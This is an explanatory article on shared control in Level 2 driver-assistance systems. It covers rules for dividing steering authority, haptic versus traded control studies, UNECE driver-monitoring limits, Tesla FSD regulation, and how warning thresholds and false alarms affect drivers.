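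In the blended design with α = 0.5, the command is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 6, or 3 degrees left, although her own wheel is straight. If half the steering angle gives half the curvature, the car follows a curve of 1,200 m radius and reaches the lane edge after 1.5 seconds. Her half of the authority delays this by less than half a second. She feels no pull on the wheel and learns of the disagreement only when the car drifts. To go straight, she must steer 6 degrees right, or 18 degrees if α is 0.25.

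Blending looks better when the driver makes the mistake, because it halves her errors too. The more important difference is that the driver sets the authority in a haptic design, by how firmly she holds the wheel, whereas the software sets it in a blended design, so the engineers need a rule for α.

### Rules for dividing authority

Wang and colleagues describe one kind of rule that divides driving into three zones. The car follows only the driver's commands while she drives safely, the controller takes over when she drives dangerously, and in between the car combines the driver's and controller's commands.

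*Composite Nonlinear Trajectory Tracking Control of Co-Driving Vehicles* (2025) instead divides control according to whether the driver and the software agree. The software multiplies their steering commands and sums the result over a short interval. If both steer the same way, the sum is positive and the controller gets a larger share, to relieve the driver. If they steer in opposite directions, the sum is negative and the driver dominates. In the roadworks example, her wheel is straight, so the product is zero and the software detects no conflict. She gains authority only once she steers right to correct the drift.

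A third rule, from *Safety-Critical Human-Machine Shared Driving for Vehicle Collision Avoidance based on Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* (2025), scores the driver's insight into a coming collision and her ability to avoid it, each from 0 to 1. The machine's share of the authority is (1 − insight) × (1 − ability), but never less than a fixed minimum. If she scores 0.5 on both, the machine gets a quarter.

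Each rule makes an assumption about who is right when the driver and the controller disagree. The three-zone rule has trouble with silent failures, because a controller that has misread the lane may also misjudge what is dangerous, and a driver who stays in the real lane can appear to be leaving it. Always giving the driver priority avoids this problem, but it also lets her swerve in panic towards a truck she hasn't seen.

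Authority can also follow the danger on the road. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *A Gradual Takeover Strategy of the Active Safety System*, have the safety system intervene more as the risk rises. They point out that the time to collision, the gap divided by the closing speed, can mislead. A car doing 31 m/s that follows 10 m behind one doing 30 m/s has a time to collision of 10 seconds. So does a car doing 6 m/s that follows 10 m behind one doing 5 m/s. They therefore add a time margin, which is how long the driver could wait before braking if the vehicle ahead braked hard now:

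time margin = (gap + v²(ahead)/2a − v²(own)/2a) / v(own)

With a = 7 m/s², the fast car has 0.18 seconds and the slow car has about 1.5 seconds. Liu and colleagues derived their risk thresholds from recordings of real driving but tested the gradual handover of authority only in simulation.

### Giving the steering back in steps

Sharing can also serve as a transition between automated and manual driving. In *Human-Machine Collaboration for Automated Vehicles via an Intelligent Two-Phase Haptic Interface*, Lv, Li and colleagues (2020) built a car that returns the steering to the driver as she recovers from doing something else. A driver-monitoring system checks whether she is paying attention to the road, and the steering system estimates how stiff her arms are, since tensed muscles suggest that she is ready to steer. The software uses both to rate her ability as low, medium or high, and caps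 her steering authority accordingly at 30 percent, 60 percent, or 90 to 100 percent.

Her actual share is the torque she applies divided by the torque the road requires, up to that cap. If a bend needs 3 N·m and she supplies 0.9, her share is 30 percent. The controller supplies the rest, partly as a force she feels on the wheel and partly by steering the car directly. The force guides her hands towards the right angle while her share is below 60 percent, and only makes small corrections above that. Once she has held her share between 90 and 100 percent for 1.5 seconds, the controller stops steering completely.

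Twenty-six people tried this in a real car at 10 m/s. They read news on a phone until a takeover request came, then steered through a bend or finished a lane change. Lv and colleagues timed them until their steering had stabilised, a stricter test than timing the first movement of the wheel. This took an average of 4.4 seconds in both tasks with the new interface, and about 8 seconds with a simpler system whose steering torque faded out.

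The comparison probably overstates the interface's benefit somewhat, because the interface pushes drivers towards the torque that counts as a finished takeover. The measure also doesn't work on a straight road, where the required torque is close to zero. More seriously for a Level 2 car, the method assumes that the controller can still calculate the right steering torque during the handover. The method can ease a planned return to manual driving, but after a silent failure it would guide the driver's hands the wrong way.

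Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2021) tested emergencies, which Lv and colleagues had not, in *Developing and evaluating an human-automation shared control takeover strategy*. They put 32 drivers in a simulator where the driver and the controller each supplied a fixed half of the steering and pedal input. The controller's half came from recordings of an experienced driver. The vehicle ahead braked at 9.8 m/s², either at the same moment as the takeover request or one second after it. Compared with a complete handover to the driver, sharing control gave a longer minimum time to collision on average, even though people generally braked later, perhaps because they were relying on the car to help. But when the request and the braking coincided, several drivers crashed while sharing control. Zhou and colleagues link bad results to a higher mental workload, though the group that did clearly worse with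 sharing contained only one person.

### The case for sharing

This leaves open whether a supervised car should share the steering with the driver throughout the trip or trade it back and forth. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) is an article based on ten years of classroom debates on the question. In it, Abbink argues for haptic sharing, de Winter for trading, and Petermeijer judges between them.

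The obvious drawback of sharing is less comfort, because the driver can't let go of the wheel and do something else. Abbink replies that a driver who is responsible for the car at every moment shouldn't do that under traded control either. Shared control lets the driver feel the controller's limits as she drives, correct it without switching it off, and keep using her steering skills. Abbink would choose traded control once manufacturers accept responsibility while the automation is on.

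His best evidence is a 2008 simulator study by Flemisch and colleagues, in which a sensor failed silently just before a curve. All the drivers who had left the steering to the automation went off the road, while those who had been sharing it stayed in their lane. De Winter objects that a complete failure at the worst possible moment is rare, which is true, but a Level 2 driver supervises the automation in order to catch rare failures.

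A survey of car owners offers weak evidence of the same effect. Some cars let the driver steer a little within the lane without switching the automation off. According to IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, owners of such cars were 40 to 48 percent less likely than other owners to say they would keep their hands off the wheel in situations that make most drivers nervous. Alexandra Mueller, who led the study, suggests that drivers hesitate to intervene if they then have to reactivate the system. The study relied on owners' answers rather than observed driving, and people who bought different brands may differ in other ways.

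### The case for trading

De Winter replies that sharing the steering gains very little in ordinary driving. In one simulator study, drivers on a narrow road strayed 7.4 cm from the lane centre on average with haptic help and 8.7 cm without it. They also drove faster with the help, at 113 km/h instead of 106, which may have cancelled any safety gain. If the aim is better lane-keeping, a controller does that best when it steers alone.

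The driver and controller can also push against each other, for example when the controller begins to overtake while the driver means to stay behind. A driver who finds this annoying may switch the system off. The conflict may be tolerable, since *Buzz Buzz* (2026) cites an experiment in which drivers had to steer harder at the start of a lane change but still felt comfortable and in control. De Winter's other complaint is that when driver and controller agree, the force on the wheel can become too small to feel, so the driver can't tell by touch whether the system is on. Sharing control can therefore cause mode confusion too.

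De Winter's strongest argument is that a driver who can correct the controller can also spoil a correct manoeuvre. Bhardwaj, Lu and colleagues tested this in a simulator with emergency steering around a pedestrian. De Winter applies their results to 1,000 emergencies, assuming that the automation steers correctly in 99 percent of them and into oncoming traffic in the rest. He expects 10 collisions if the automation acts alone, 55 if the driver shares control with strong guidance, and 228 with weak guidance. He calculates that the automation would still do better alone if it were right only 75 percent of the time.

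These numbers support automatic emergency manoeuvres, which Abbink accepts anyway because they handle moments too fast for people. They are weaker evidence about a controller that has failed to notice the danger. When the automation in the same experiment did nothing or steered the wrong way, trading led to more collisions than sharing. Whether sharing or trading is safer in a Level 2 car therefore depends largely on how often the controller misses the hazard altogether, and de Winter's 99 percent figure is an assumption.

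### Petermeijer's compromise

Petermeijer thinks each side has picked the conditions that suit it. In simple surroundings, the controller can warn of its limits early, so trading control works, provided the car can bring itself to safety. In more complex traffic, nobody knows in advance how long the driver will have to take over, and sharing control is better because she is already steering. In the most complex traffic, such as a crowded city centre, she should drive by herself. De Winter and colleagues draw this as curves, which they call hypothetical.

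The driver's time budget for taking over may be a better guide than the complexity of the environment. Interstate 10 at night was simple, yet the driver in the San Antonio crash got no warning. In a car that can fail silently, the time budget may be zero anywhere. Sharing the steering might not have helped that driver, since the car had failed to brake. A haptic accelerator applies the same idea to speed by pushing back against the driver's foot as the gap ahead closes. Abbink's laboratory built one, and he says it helps drivers respond faster when the automation fails.

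Petermeijer also doubts Abbink's central claim that physical steering keeps people mentally engaged. He finds little evidence for it, and he thinks long use of shared steering could produce drivers who hold the wheel without paying attention. The Volvo test-track drivers who had to hold the wheel crashed about as often as those who didn't, which fits his worry, although in that test the car was doing the steering.

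### Twenty-four drivers and a motorcyclist

Few experiments have directly compared sharing control with trading it. George, Suryana and colleagues, including Abbink, did so for silent failures in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026). They wanted to know how far drivers experience meaningful human control, roughly the idea that automation should respond to human reasons and leave somebody answerable for what it does.

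Twenty-four students and researchers aged 23 to 36 wore virtual-reality headsets and held a force-feedback steering wheel. Their simulated car kept to 50 km/h on a two-lane road, and they had to pull into the oncoming lane to overtake slower traffic. Each drove once manually, then four times with haptic sharing and four times with traded control, in random order. In every automated drive, the controller failed to detect one motorcyclist and steered across the rider's path without warning. Under traded control, drivers took over all the steering when they applied a torque above 0.2 N·m. The controller gradually resumed steering after the torque had stayed below that level for a second.

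| Measure | Haptic sharing compared with trading |
|---|---|
| Reaction time to the failure | Shorter by 1.33 standard deviations |
| Highest steering torque the driver applied | Lower by 0.57 |
| Shortest time to collision with the motorcyclist | Longer by 0.35 |
| Number of takeovers | Higher by 1.37 |
| Conflict between torques, steering reversals, smoothness, deviation from the controller's path | No clear difference |

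After each automated drive, participants rated seven statements from 1 to 10. They rated shared control higher than traded control for having enough control, understanding the car, working together with it, safety and trust. George and colleagues treat these differences as exploratory. Ratings for feeling responsible were fairly high in both conditions. One participant commented that they felt less responsible when the shared wheel forced a move, and another said they felt less responsible when traded control left them nothing to do.

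The more the two torques opposed each other, the less people felt that the car understood them. The controller followed a fixed path with no understanding of the driver, so tuning alone can make people feel understood. People who reacted later to the failure also tended to report more control, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. A driver's feeling of control is therefore poor evidence that she has it.

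The two largest differences in the table may be partly due to how George and colleagues defined a reaction and a takeover. Under sharing, they counted either one when the driver's torque began to oppose the controller's, but under trading they counted it when the driver took authority away from the controller. The longer time to collision doesn't depend on these definitions, so it is better evidence that sharing helped, though the effect is modest. Participants also knew that the system might cause collisions, and it tried to cause one in every automated drive. They drove for only about 14 minutes, which was too short for them to grow complacent, so Petermeijer's doubt about long use remains untested.

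## Monitoring the supervisor and holding attention

A driver's attention can lapse whether she shares the steering or leaves it to the controller, and the car may show no sign of it. Manufacturers therefore fit sensors that track her hands, head and eyes. Software has to infer from this data whether she would step in if the controller made a mistake. It also reminds her to supervise and may stop the car if she doesn't respond.

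### What the sensors measure

The simplest sensor sits in the steering column and measures torque, the twisting force the driver applies to the wheel. On a straight road, relaxed hands apply almost none, so the car may prompt a driver to hold the wheel when she already is. A touch sensor in the rim avoids this by detecting a hand electrically, but a driver with a hand on the rim may not be ready to steer.

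The other measurements come from a camera facing the driver, usually with infrared light so it works at night. Software locates her face, calculates which way her head is turned, and uses the position of her pupils to estimate where she is looking. It can also measure how far her eyelids are open. A common index of drowsiness is the share of a minute during which the lids cover at least 80 percent of the pupils.

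| Sensor | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Steering torque | Twisting force on the wheel | Hands that rest lightly on the wheel |
| Touch | Contact with the rim | A driver who holds the wheel but looks elsewhere |
| Head pose | Direction of the face | Eyes lowered to a phone while the head stays up |
| Gaze | Direction of the eyes | A driver who looks at a hazard without responding to it |
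| Eyelids | How far and how long the eyes close | Daydreaming with open eyes |

*How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation* (Cabrall, Eriksson and colleagues, 2018) compared the Level 2 systems then on sale. Most manufacturers judged engagement mainly from the steering, and only General Motors used a driver-facing camera. Cameras have since become much more common. In the United States, Tesla switched Full Self-Driving to cabin-camera monitoring in 2024 and stopped requiring drivers to hold the wheel, whatever the speed, according to UA.News' *Dutch regulator approves stricter Tesla driver monitoring*.

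### Hands, eyes and mind

A driver can hold the wheel with one hand while reading a message on the phone in her other hand, or watch the road with both hands in her lap. She can also pass every check a sensor could make, with her hands on the wheel and her eyes on the car ahead, while thinking about work or assuming that the controller will brake.

The Volvo test-track experiment shows how much this last case matters. More than a quarter of the drivers hit an obstacle they were looking at, and a monitor that checked only their eyes would have rated nearly all of those who crashed as engaged just before impact.

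Regulators know about this gap. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) drafts vehicle rules that the EU and many other countries apply. Its *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers Level 2 systems under the name "driver control assistance systems". The regulation defines disengagement broadly, as a driver's inability to perceive, plan or decide safely and to intervene. But it requires checks only of whether her hands are off the wheel and whether her eyes or head point away from the driving task. UNECE concedes in the introduction that monitoring systems cannot yet directly assess "cognitive disengagement".

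### One lapse, step by step

Suppose a driver on a motorway at 120 km/h picks up her phone and reads it, keeping her other hand on the wheel. Her car has a system that meets the 2024 text of Regulation 171. The camera detects that her gaze has left the areas relevant to driving, which the manufacturer has to specify. The dashboard does not count as one of them. If she doesn't look up, the car must respond no later than this:

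| Time since she looked away | What the car must do | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | Ask her to look at the road, normally with a visual signal and a sound or vibration | 167 m |
| 8 s | Repeat the request more intensely, always with sound or vibration | 267 m |
| 13 s | Tell her to take over the steering, or the steering and speed, at once | 433 m |
| 18 s | Begin to bring the car to a safe stop | 600 m |

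If the car then brakes at 2 m/s², it takes another 17 seconds and 278 m to stop, about 35 seconds and 880 m after the driver looked away. On a motorway, a car that can propose or start its own lane changes must also be able to change lanes during the stop, and must be designed to move towards a slower or emergency lane where that is safe. If the driver lets the car reach such a stop more than once, the system must stay off until she restarts the car.

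The limits for hands are longer. The first request must come once the driver's hands have been off the wheel for 5 seconds, or 10 if the camera confirms that she is watching the road. A sound or vibration must follow within another 10 seconds, and the car must begin to stop within 10 seconds of that. A driver who watches the road but never touches the wheel can therefore travel for up to 30 seconds before the car must begin to stop.

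Manufacturers may act sooner or skip stages, but the limits address long lapses much better than short ones. In the 5 seconds before the first reminder, the car in the example travels further than the distance an attentive driver needs to stop.

A driver may also look up briefly without taking much in. UNECE Regulation 171 lets a car count her as engaged again after a glance of suitable length, with a minimum of 0.2 seconds. If 0.2 seconds were always enough, she could look away for 4.8 seconds out of every 5, or 96 percent of the time, and never get a reminder. The regulation therefore also requires a strategy for repeated short glances away, such as demanding a longer look at the road, but leaves the details to the manufacturer. One weakness of Ford's system in the San Antonio crash was that a brief glance reset its timer.

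For drowsiness, Regulation 171 similarly requires the manufacturer to have some way of checking on a driver who has made no input for a long time, but sets no limit in seconds. The UN's vehicle-rules forum has since voted 35 to none to adopt a separate regulation on drowsiness warnings (GlobalAutoRegs, *Driver Drowsiness and Attention Warning (DDAW) System*, 2026).

A car approved under a later series of amendments may have to meet different limits from those set in 2024. A first series has followed, and a second, with changes to the monitoring rules, went to a vote in June 2026.

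### How an American system compares

No American authority approves driver-assistance software before it goes on sale, as TechCentral.ie's *Tesla's Christmas wish* points out. Manufacturers set their own limits and can change them in a software update. Ford's five-second limit on glances away from the road happens to match the UN limit for a first request.

The best description of a full warning sequence is old. Cabrall and colleagues timed the warnings from Tesla's Autopilot using videos that owners posted in 2016 and 2017, when the car checked only for hands on the wheel. The table counts from the first visual warning because the videos show the later steps more clearly than they show how long the driver's hands had been off the wheel before that warning.

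| Seconds after the first warning | UN limit for hands | UN limit for eyes | Autopilot, 2016–17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First required or observed sound | 10 | 3 | 15 |
| Car begins to slow | 20 | 13 | 30 |

Autopilot let drivers keep their hands off the wheel 50% longer than the UNECE limit, and it set no limit on how long they could look away from the road. Its lockout was stricter, because it disabled steering assistance for the rest of the drive after one ignored sequence of warnings, whereas UNECE requires this only after more than one.

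Tesla's current US rules are looser about hands, since drivers need not touch the wheel, but stricter about eyes, which a camera now checks. How strict they are depends on the software version. UA.News, citing Electrek, reports that Tesla has recently relaxed its reminders. In November 2025, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said that within a month or two the company would effectively allow drivers to text while using Full Self-Driving. A month later, he said this depended on the traffic. Texting while driving is illegal in 49 states. A monitoring system that allowed it would let Level 2 drivers disengage as if they were in a Level 3 car, still without a guarantee that the controller would call them back in time.

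### Changing what the controller does

Monitoring estimates the driver's state and alerts her to it. Attention management also changes how the car drives. If the driver looks away, a car that only monitors her beeps and continues at 120 km/h, while one that also manages her attention might slow down, leave a larger gap or postpone a lane change until she looks up.

Slowing the car can help even before the driver reacts. Suppose she needs 3 seconds to respond and then brakes at 7 m/s². She needs 179 m to stop from 120 km/h but 138 m from 100 km/h, so slowing by 20 km/h shortens her stopping distance by 41 m. The drawbacks are a slower trip and possibly a hazard for the traffic behind if the car slows abruptly.

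UNECE already requires a little of this. While the car is warning the driver about her attention, it must not start a manoeuvre she has commanded or confirmed, or take a bend harder than usual. It must also stay in its lane if the camera temporarily can't follow her gaze. These rules restrict what the controller attempts, but the car can keep its speed until the sequence ends in a stop.

Tesla's system has moved further in this direction in the Netherlands. According to Playtech.ro's *Tesla îți cere mâinile pe volan peste 130 km/h în Europa*, an update that the Dutch vehicle authority approved on 16 November 2026 can record a full violation as soon as the driver looks away while the car is performing a manoeuvre. The update also requires hands on the wheel above 130 km/h. It makes sense to demand more of the driver when she would have the least time to react, but she still has to notice any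 error the car makes.

### Six families of solutions

Reminders and emergency stops come after a driver has stopped paying attention. Cabrall and colleagues looked for ways to keep drivers engaged in the first place, and sorted the recommendations in research on human supervision into six families. The bracketed examples are illustrative.

1. Avoid the role, so that nobody has to supervise (sell cars that people drive and cars that need no watching, with nothing in between).
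2. Reduce the role in fact (let the automation run for less of each trip, or do fewer tasks).
3. Change how the role feels (have the driver share the steering, so that she feels she is driving).
4. Train people, select them, or reward good supervision (turn attentive driving into a game with a score).
5. Support the driver's thinking (show her which vehicles the controller has detected).
6. Use the surroundings and the task (ask for more attention as the car approaches a junction).

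About 70 percent or more of the surveyed studies recommended something from the fifth and sixth families. Around half recommended something from the second and fourth, fewer than a fifth from the third, and fewer than one in twenty from the first.

These figures count recommendations, so they are little evidence of which remedies work. The low figure for avoiding the role is unsurprising, because people who study how to supervise automation have usually accepted that someone will have to do it. Banks and colleagues are an exception. They watched videos of people using Autopilot on real roads, saw signs of complacency and over-trust, and concluded that a person should either control at least one of steering and speed or leave the loop entirely, which means going straight to Level 4.

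That conclusion follows if no combination of the other five families keeps drivers attentive enough. The evidence on complacency makes it plausible that none does, but few experiments have lasted long enough to test this. Cabrall and colleagues take the more practical view that a range of remedies might help while Level 2 cars remain on sale.

### Choosing alerts by probability

A car that can flash a light, sound a chime, vibrate the seat and slow down needs a way to decide which to use and when. Stronger alerts may regain a driver's attention faster but annoy her more, and if she is annoyed enough, she may switch the system off. Calinescu, Alasmari and Gleirscher (2021) treat this choice as a mathematical problem in *Maintaining driver attentiveness in shared-control autonomous driving*. They call their project Safe-SCAD (safety of shared control in autonomous driving).

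The controller repeatedly assesses the driver's attention. Sensors record her eye movements, heart rate and sweating, along with the car's speed, steering and pedal use. A neural network called DeepTake uses these data to predict whether she would respond to a takeover request, how long she would take, and how well she would then drive. The software combines the predictions with the car's speed to classify her as attentive, semi-attentive or inattentive. A driver who needs four seconds to take over might count as attentive in slow traffic but not at a higher speed. If the network has not proved robust on the kind of data the sensors are recording, the software lowers the rating as a precaution.

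The controller then picks alerts and a speed. To find a good policy in advance, Calinescu and colleagues model the driver as a continuous-time Markov chain, which is a set of states with a rate for each move between them. If a semi-attentive driver recovers at rate r and becomes inattentive at rate w, then

chance of recovering first = r / (r + w)

average time in the state = 1 / (r + w)

In an invented example of this trade-off, w is 0.05 per second whatever the car does. A chime causes 1 unit of nuisance per second, and a chime with a vibrating seat causes 4.

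| Alert | r, per second | Chance of recovering first | Average time in the state | Total nuisance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 67% | 6.7 s | 0 |
| Chime | 0.20 | 80% | 4.0 s | 4.0 |
| Chime and seat | 0.50 | 91% | 1.8 s | 7.3 |

No option in the table is both safer and less annoying than another, because each gain in safety brings some annoyance. Such options are called Pareto-optimal. The software would discard a flashing light that annoyed the driver more than the chime without regaining her attention any sooner. Calinescu and colleagues also count progress with the journey, because slowing the car lowers the risk but delays the driver. Somebody still has to choose among the remaining policies by judging how much annoyance or delay a given reduction in risk is worth.

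Even a small version of the problem has too many policies to try them all. With three levels of attentiveness, two alerts and two speeds, the controller has 8 possible actions in each of 16 situations, so there are 8¹⁶ (about 280 trillion) possible policies. Calinescu and colleagues search them with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and varies the best policies found so far. A separate program calculates each candidate's expected risk, nuisance and progress over a set number of hours.

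The calculation is only as accurate as its rates, which have to come from data on real drivers. The model is also memoryless, so it treats a chime as equally effective the first time and the five-hundredth, which is doubtful for drivers who hear it on every commute.

Calinescu and colleagues describe their work as in progress and designed it first for Levels 3 and 4, particularly for a lane-keeping system that drives at up to 60 km/h. At those levels the car can perform a minimal-risk manoeuvre if the driver doesn't respond, so a wrong estimate of her attention usually causes an unnecessary alert or stop. But in a Level 2 car, a driver whom the software wrongly rates as attentive may be the only protection against a silent failure.

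### How well monitoring works

The best-known ratings of these safeguards come from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, the American body that ran the Volvo field trial. In its first round, in March 2024, it tested 14 systems for how they monitored drivers, how quickly they escalated their reminders and what they did when a driver failed to respond, among other things. It rated none of them good, one Lexus system acceptable, one system each from General Motors and Nissan marginal, and the other 11 poor, including Autopilot and Full Self-Driving. The ratings measure whether a system has the features the institute thinks it should have, not how many crashes those features prevent. Manufacturers have since updated their software, so a poor rating from 2024 may no longer be accurate for the same model.

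Predicting whether a driver is ready is harder than detecting where she looks. Calinescu and colleagues report that DeepTake was right 96 percent of the time about whether a driver would respond, 93 percent about how long she would take, and 83 percent about how well she would drive afterwards. It was therefore wrong about one time in six on the prediction that matters most for avoiding a crash. They consider this accurate enough for a car that can always make itself safe, but a Level 2 car can't.

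*When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, July 2026) suggests one reason why prediction is difficult. Participants in a driving simulator took over when they met either a pedestrian or a crashed vehicle. Before the takeover, they had no other task, held a conversation, or did a task that loaded their working memory. Sensors recorded their heart rhythm, sweating and blood flow in the front of the brain, while the simulator recorded their driving.

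The type of hazard affected the takeover most. Pedestrians led to longer and more variable manoeuvres than crashed vehicles did. The secondary tasks had smaller effects on how people drove, and the bodily measurements varied less consistently from task to task. Some of the difference between hazards is probably due to pedestrians moving, since a driver may have to wait and see where they go. But if the hazard affects the takeover more than the driver's mental state does, a monitor that observes only the driver can't predict how well she will cope. It would need to combine her state with what the car has detected outside, and in a silent failure the car may have missed the hazard.

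The study suggests that adding physiological sensors may improve predictions less than one would expect from their cost and complexity. It does not show that distraction is harmless, because neither task required participants to look away from the road or hold anything, and the meta-analysis of takeover times found that holding a phone or tablet slowed people by 1.33 seconds.

### Tesla's record in the United States

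In December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2 million cars, nearly all of its cars on American roads, to make sure drivers paid attention while using Autopilot. A software update made the alerts more prominent and suspended Autopilot use for drivers who repeatedly ignored them. NHTSA opened an inquiry the following April into whether the update was enough, after crashes in cars that had received it.

According to CNA, the congressman Raja Krishnamoorthi asked the US transport secretary on 10 September 2026 to act on misuse of Autopilot and Full Self-Driving. He cited an NBC News report that identified 43 videos of people apparently asleep in the driver's seat of moving Teslas, 17 of them from 2026. He also asked whether NHTSA had evaluated the safeguards in conditions where the camera can't see the driver properly. Some drivers deliberately defeat the monitor, so a sensor that works on cooperative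 volunteers may do worse in everyday use.

Forty-three videos can't show how common sleeping is, because people film and share what looks shocking, some drivers may have been pretending, and a video taken from the next lane doesn't show whether the automation was on. There is also no count of the drivers whom the monitor woke, so the videos are better evidence that the monitoring can fail than of how often it does. One genuine video lasting a minute or two would be enough to show that a sleeping driver had not triggered a stop within the roughly 35 seconds calculated above for a car under the UN limits.

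In October 2026, a Tesla hit a parked patrol car in Fairfield. When news outlets reported the crash, the only evidence that the driver had been asleep with Full Self-Driving on was his own statement. If the system was off, the crash is not evidence about its monitoring. If his statement was correct, the camera may have failed to detect that his eyes were closed, or he may have fallen asleep only seconds before the crash. A car that met the UN limits could travel 600 m at motorway speed before it had to begin stopping. The car's data could show how long his eyes had been closed and which warnings it gave.

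CNA reports that in March 2026 NHTSA also escalated an investigation of 3.2 million Teslas with Full Self-Driving because the system might fail to detect problems or warn drivers in poor visibility. As part of the investigation, the agency has asked Tesla to explain Musk's remarks about texting.

### European approval

In Europe, an authority has to approve such a system before drivers can use it. The RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, gave Full Self-Driving (Supervised) its first European approval on 10 April 2026, after 18 months of testing and 1.6 million kilometres of driving on European roads, according to The Next Web's *The Netherlands becomes the first European country to approve Tesla's FSD Supervised* (2026). Tesla has since renamed the European version Tesla Assisted Driving, after Germany's transport ministry objected to the old name.

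Regulation 171 covers only part of what the system does. For the rest, the RDW used Article 39 of the EU's vehicle-approval law, which allows an exemption for new technology if the manufacturer shows that it is at least as safe as the existing rules require. BMW and Ford already have approval for hands-free driving on European motorways. Tesla's system extends it to cities and rural roads.

UNECE's rules have been moving in the same direction, though more slowly. ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) explains that the second series of amendments would let a car start manoeuvres such as overtaking without asking the driver. Drivers could take their hands off the wheel on motorways but not elsewhere. ETSC's *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026), a letter from the road-safety council to the RDW, argues that Tesla's system appears to go beyond even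 this.

When a UNECE working party discussed the second series in January 2026, China's delegate asked whether anyone had evaluated the safety of the earlier versions, and Norway's asked something similar. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026), the chair of the drafting group replied that each series added new uses and was not prompted by safety problems in the previous one. Norway's delegate welcomed the better driver monitoring but worried that the new freedoms would bring Level 2 systems too close to automated driving. Drivers may also trust a car too much when it does more of the driving.

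The RDW relies heavily on monitoring to defend its approval of FSD Supervised. It says that a driver can't read a newspaper while using the system, because the system will warn her and become temporarily unavailable if she remains inattentive. In its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, the RDW adds that it did extensive testing of its own and did not rely only on Tesla's data. Outsiders can't check this because, as Popa reports, the RDW sealed its safety review at Tesla's request.

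The Dutch road figures are encouraging but weak evidence. The Dutch authorities said in June that nearly 40,000 Teslas had covered about 24 million kilometres with the software "without any relevant incidents", according to TechCentral.ie, which questioned what would count as an irrelevant one. At the American rate of roughly one fatal crash per 129 million km, ordinary drivers would have about a five in six chance of covering 24 million km without a fatal crash. The Dutch total is therefore much too small to show whether supervision works better or worse than manual driving.

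By mid-November ten other countries had recognised the Dutch approval. UA.News' *Tesla limits speeding for driver-assistance system in Europe* reports that Tesla had meanwhile lowered the maximum speed a driver can set from 50 percent above the speed limit to 10 percent above it. Sweden's transport administration had wanted the EU to withhold approval unless Tesla removed the ability to speed altogether.

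At the start of December 2026 the EU had not decided whether to approve the system. A committee of national experts may vote on 15 December, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026). Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. Germany has said it will vote in favour, while France has said it won't authorise the system as it stands. If the committee rejects the request, the Danish road authority expects the Dutch approval to lapse after six months, along with every national approval based on it.

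## What makes a warning work

The reminders described so far respond to what the driver is doing. Other warnings alert her to a hazard on the road or a problem in the controller. Unlike a takeover request, a warning doesn't transfer control.

### The chain from hazard to brake pedal

Suppose a Level 2 car is approaching a truck stopped on a motorway, and the setting sun is shining into the car's cameras. A warning prevents the crash only if six things happen in order.

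| Step | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| The controller detects the hazard | Glare hides the truck, so no alarm sounds |
| It signals in time | The alarm sounds one second before impact |
| The driver notices | An icon lights up on the screen while she is checking a mirror |
| She understands | She takes the chime for a seat-belt reminder |
| She believes it | The same chime sounded for three bridges that morning |
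| She acts | She brakes gently when she needs to brake hard |

If each of the six steps succeeds 95 percent of the time once the earlier ones have succeeded, the whole chain succeeds only 74 percent of the time (0.95⁶). If the driver believes only half of the warnings, the success rate falls to 39 percent, even with the same sensors.

The steps also affect each other. A detector tuned to catch more trucks will also mistake more bridges for trucks, so the driver will believe fewer of its warnings.

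### Why most alarms can be wrong

Signal detection theory, which helped explain why watchers miss rare events, also applies to the detector in the car. Each time the detector checks the road, a hazard is either present or absent, and the detector either sounds an alarm or stays silent. The four possible outcomes are a hit, a miss, a false alarm and a correct silence.

Suppose that 1 check in 1,000 involves a real hazard. The detector catches 95 percent of real hazards and sounds a false alarm in 1 percent of harmless checks. In 100,000 checks, the outcomes are:

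| | Alarm | Silence |
|---|---|---|
| Real hazard (100 checks) | 95 hits | 5 misses |
| No hazard (99,900 checks) | 999 false alarms | 98,901 correct silences |

Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms are right, or 8.7 percent. The detector rarely errs on any one harmless check, but there are 999 harmless checks for every real hazard. In general, if b is the share of checks with a real hazard, h the hit rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

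share of alarms that are right = h·b / (h·b + f·(1 − b))

Catching every hazard would raise the share of alarms that are right only to 9.1 percent. For half the alarms to be right while the detector still catches 95 percent of hazards, the false-alarm rate must fall to about 0.095 percent, less than a tenth of what it was.

Engineers can lower the false-alarm rate by raising the detector's threshold, the amount of evidence required to trigger an alarm, but the detector then misses more hazards. If the evidence follows the usual bell curves, raising the threshold until half the alarms are correct increases misses from 5 to 21 in every hundred hazards. A better sensor could reduce false alarms without causing more misses.

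The detector could also wait for two positive checks in a row. If its errors were independent, 90 percent of its alarms would then be right, and it would still catch 90 percent of hazards. But a bridge that looks like a stopped car in one camera image usually looks like one in the next, so the real gain is smaller.

Assuming one hazard in 1,000 checks is also generous, because a detector that checks once a second would then meet 3.6 real hazards an hour. If only one check in a million involved a real hazard, the detector would meet one about every 280 hours of driving. For half its alarms to be right, it could then sound a false alarm only about once every 290 hours.

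### Where to set the threshold

A detector that is usually wrong can still be worth having, because a crash is much worse than a needless beep. Let p be the probability that the hazard is real, given what the sensors show at that moment. The standard rule is to warn when

p × cost of a miss > (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

If a missed warning is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the car should warn whenever the probability of a crash exceeds about 0.1 percent. A designer who required half of all alarms to be correct would therefore allow too many crashes.

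But the rule assumes that a warning always prevents the harm. If the driver acts in time on only one warning in ten, each warning is worth a tenth as much, and p has to exceed about 1 percent. Part of the harm of a false alarm is that it can make her less likely to act on later warnings, and that part is hard to measure.

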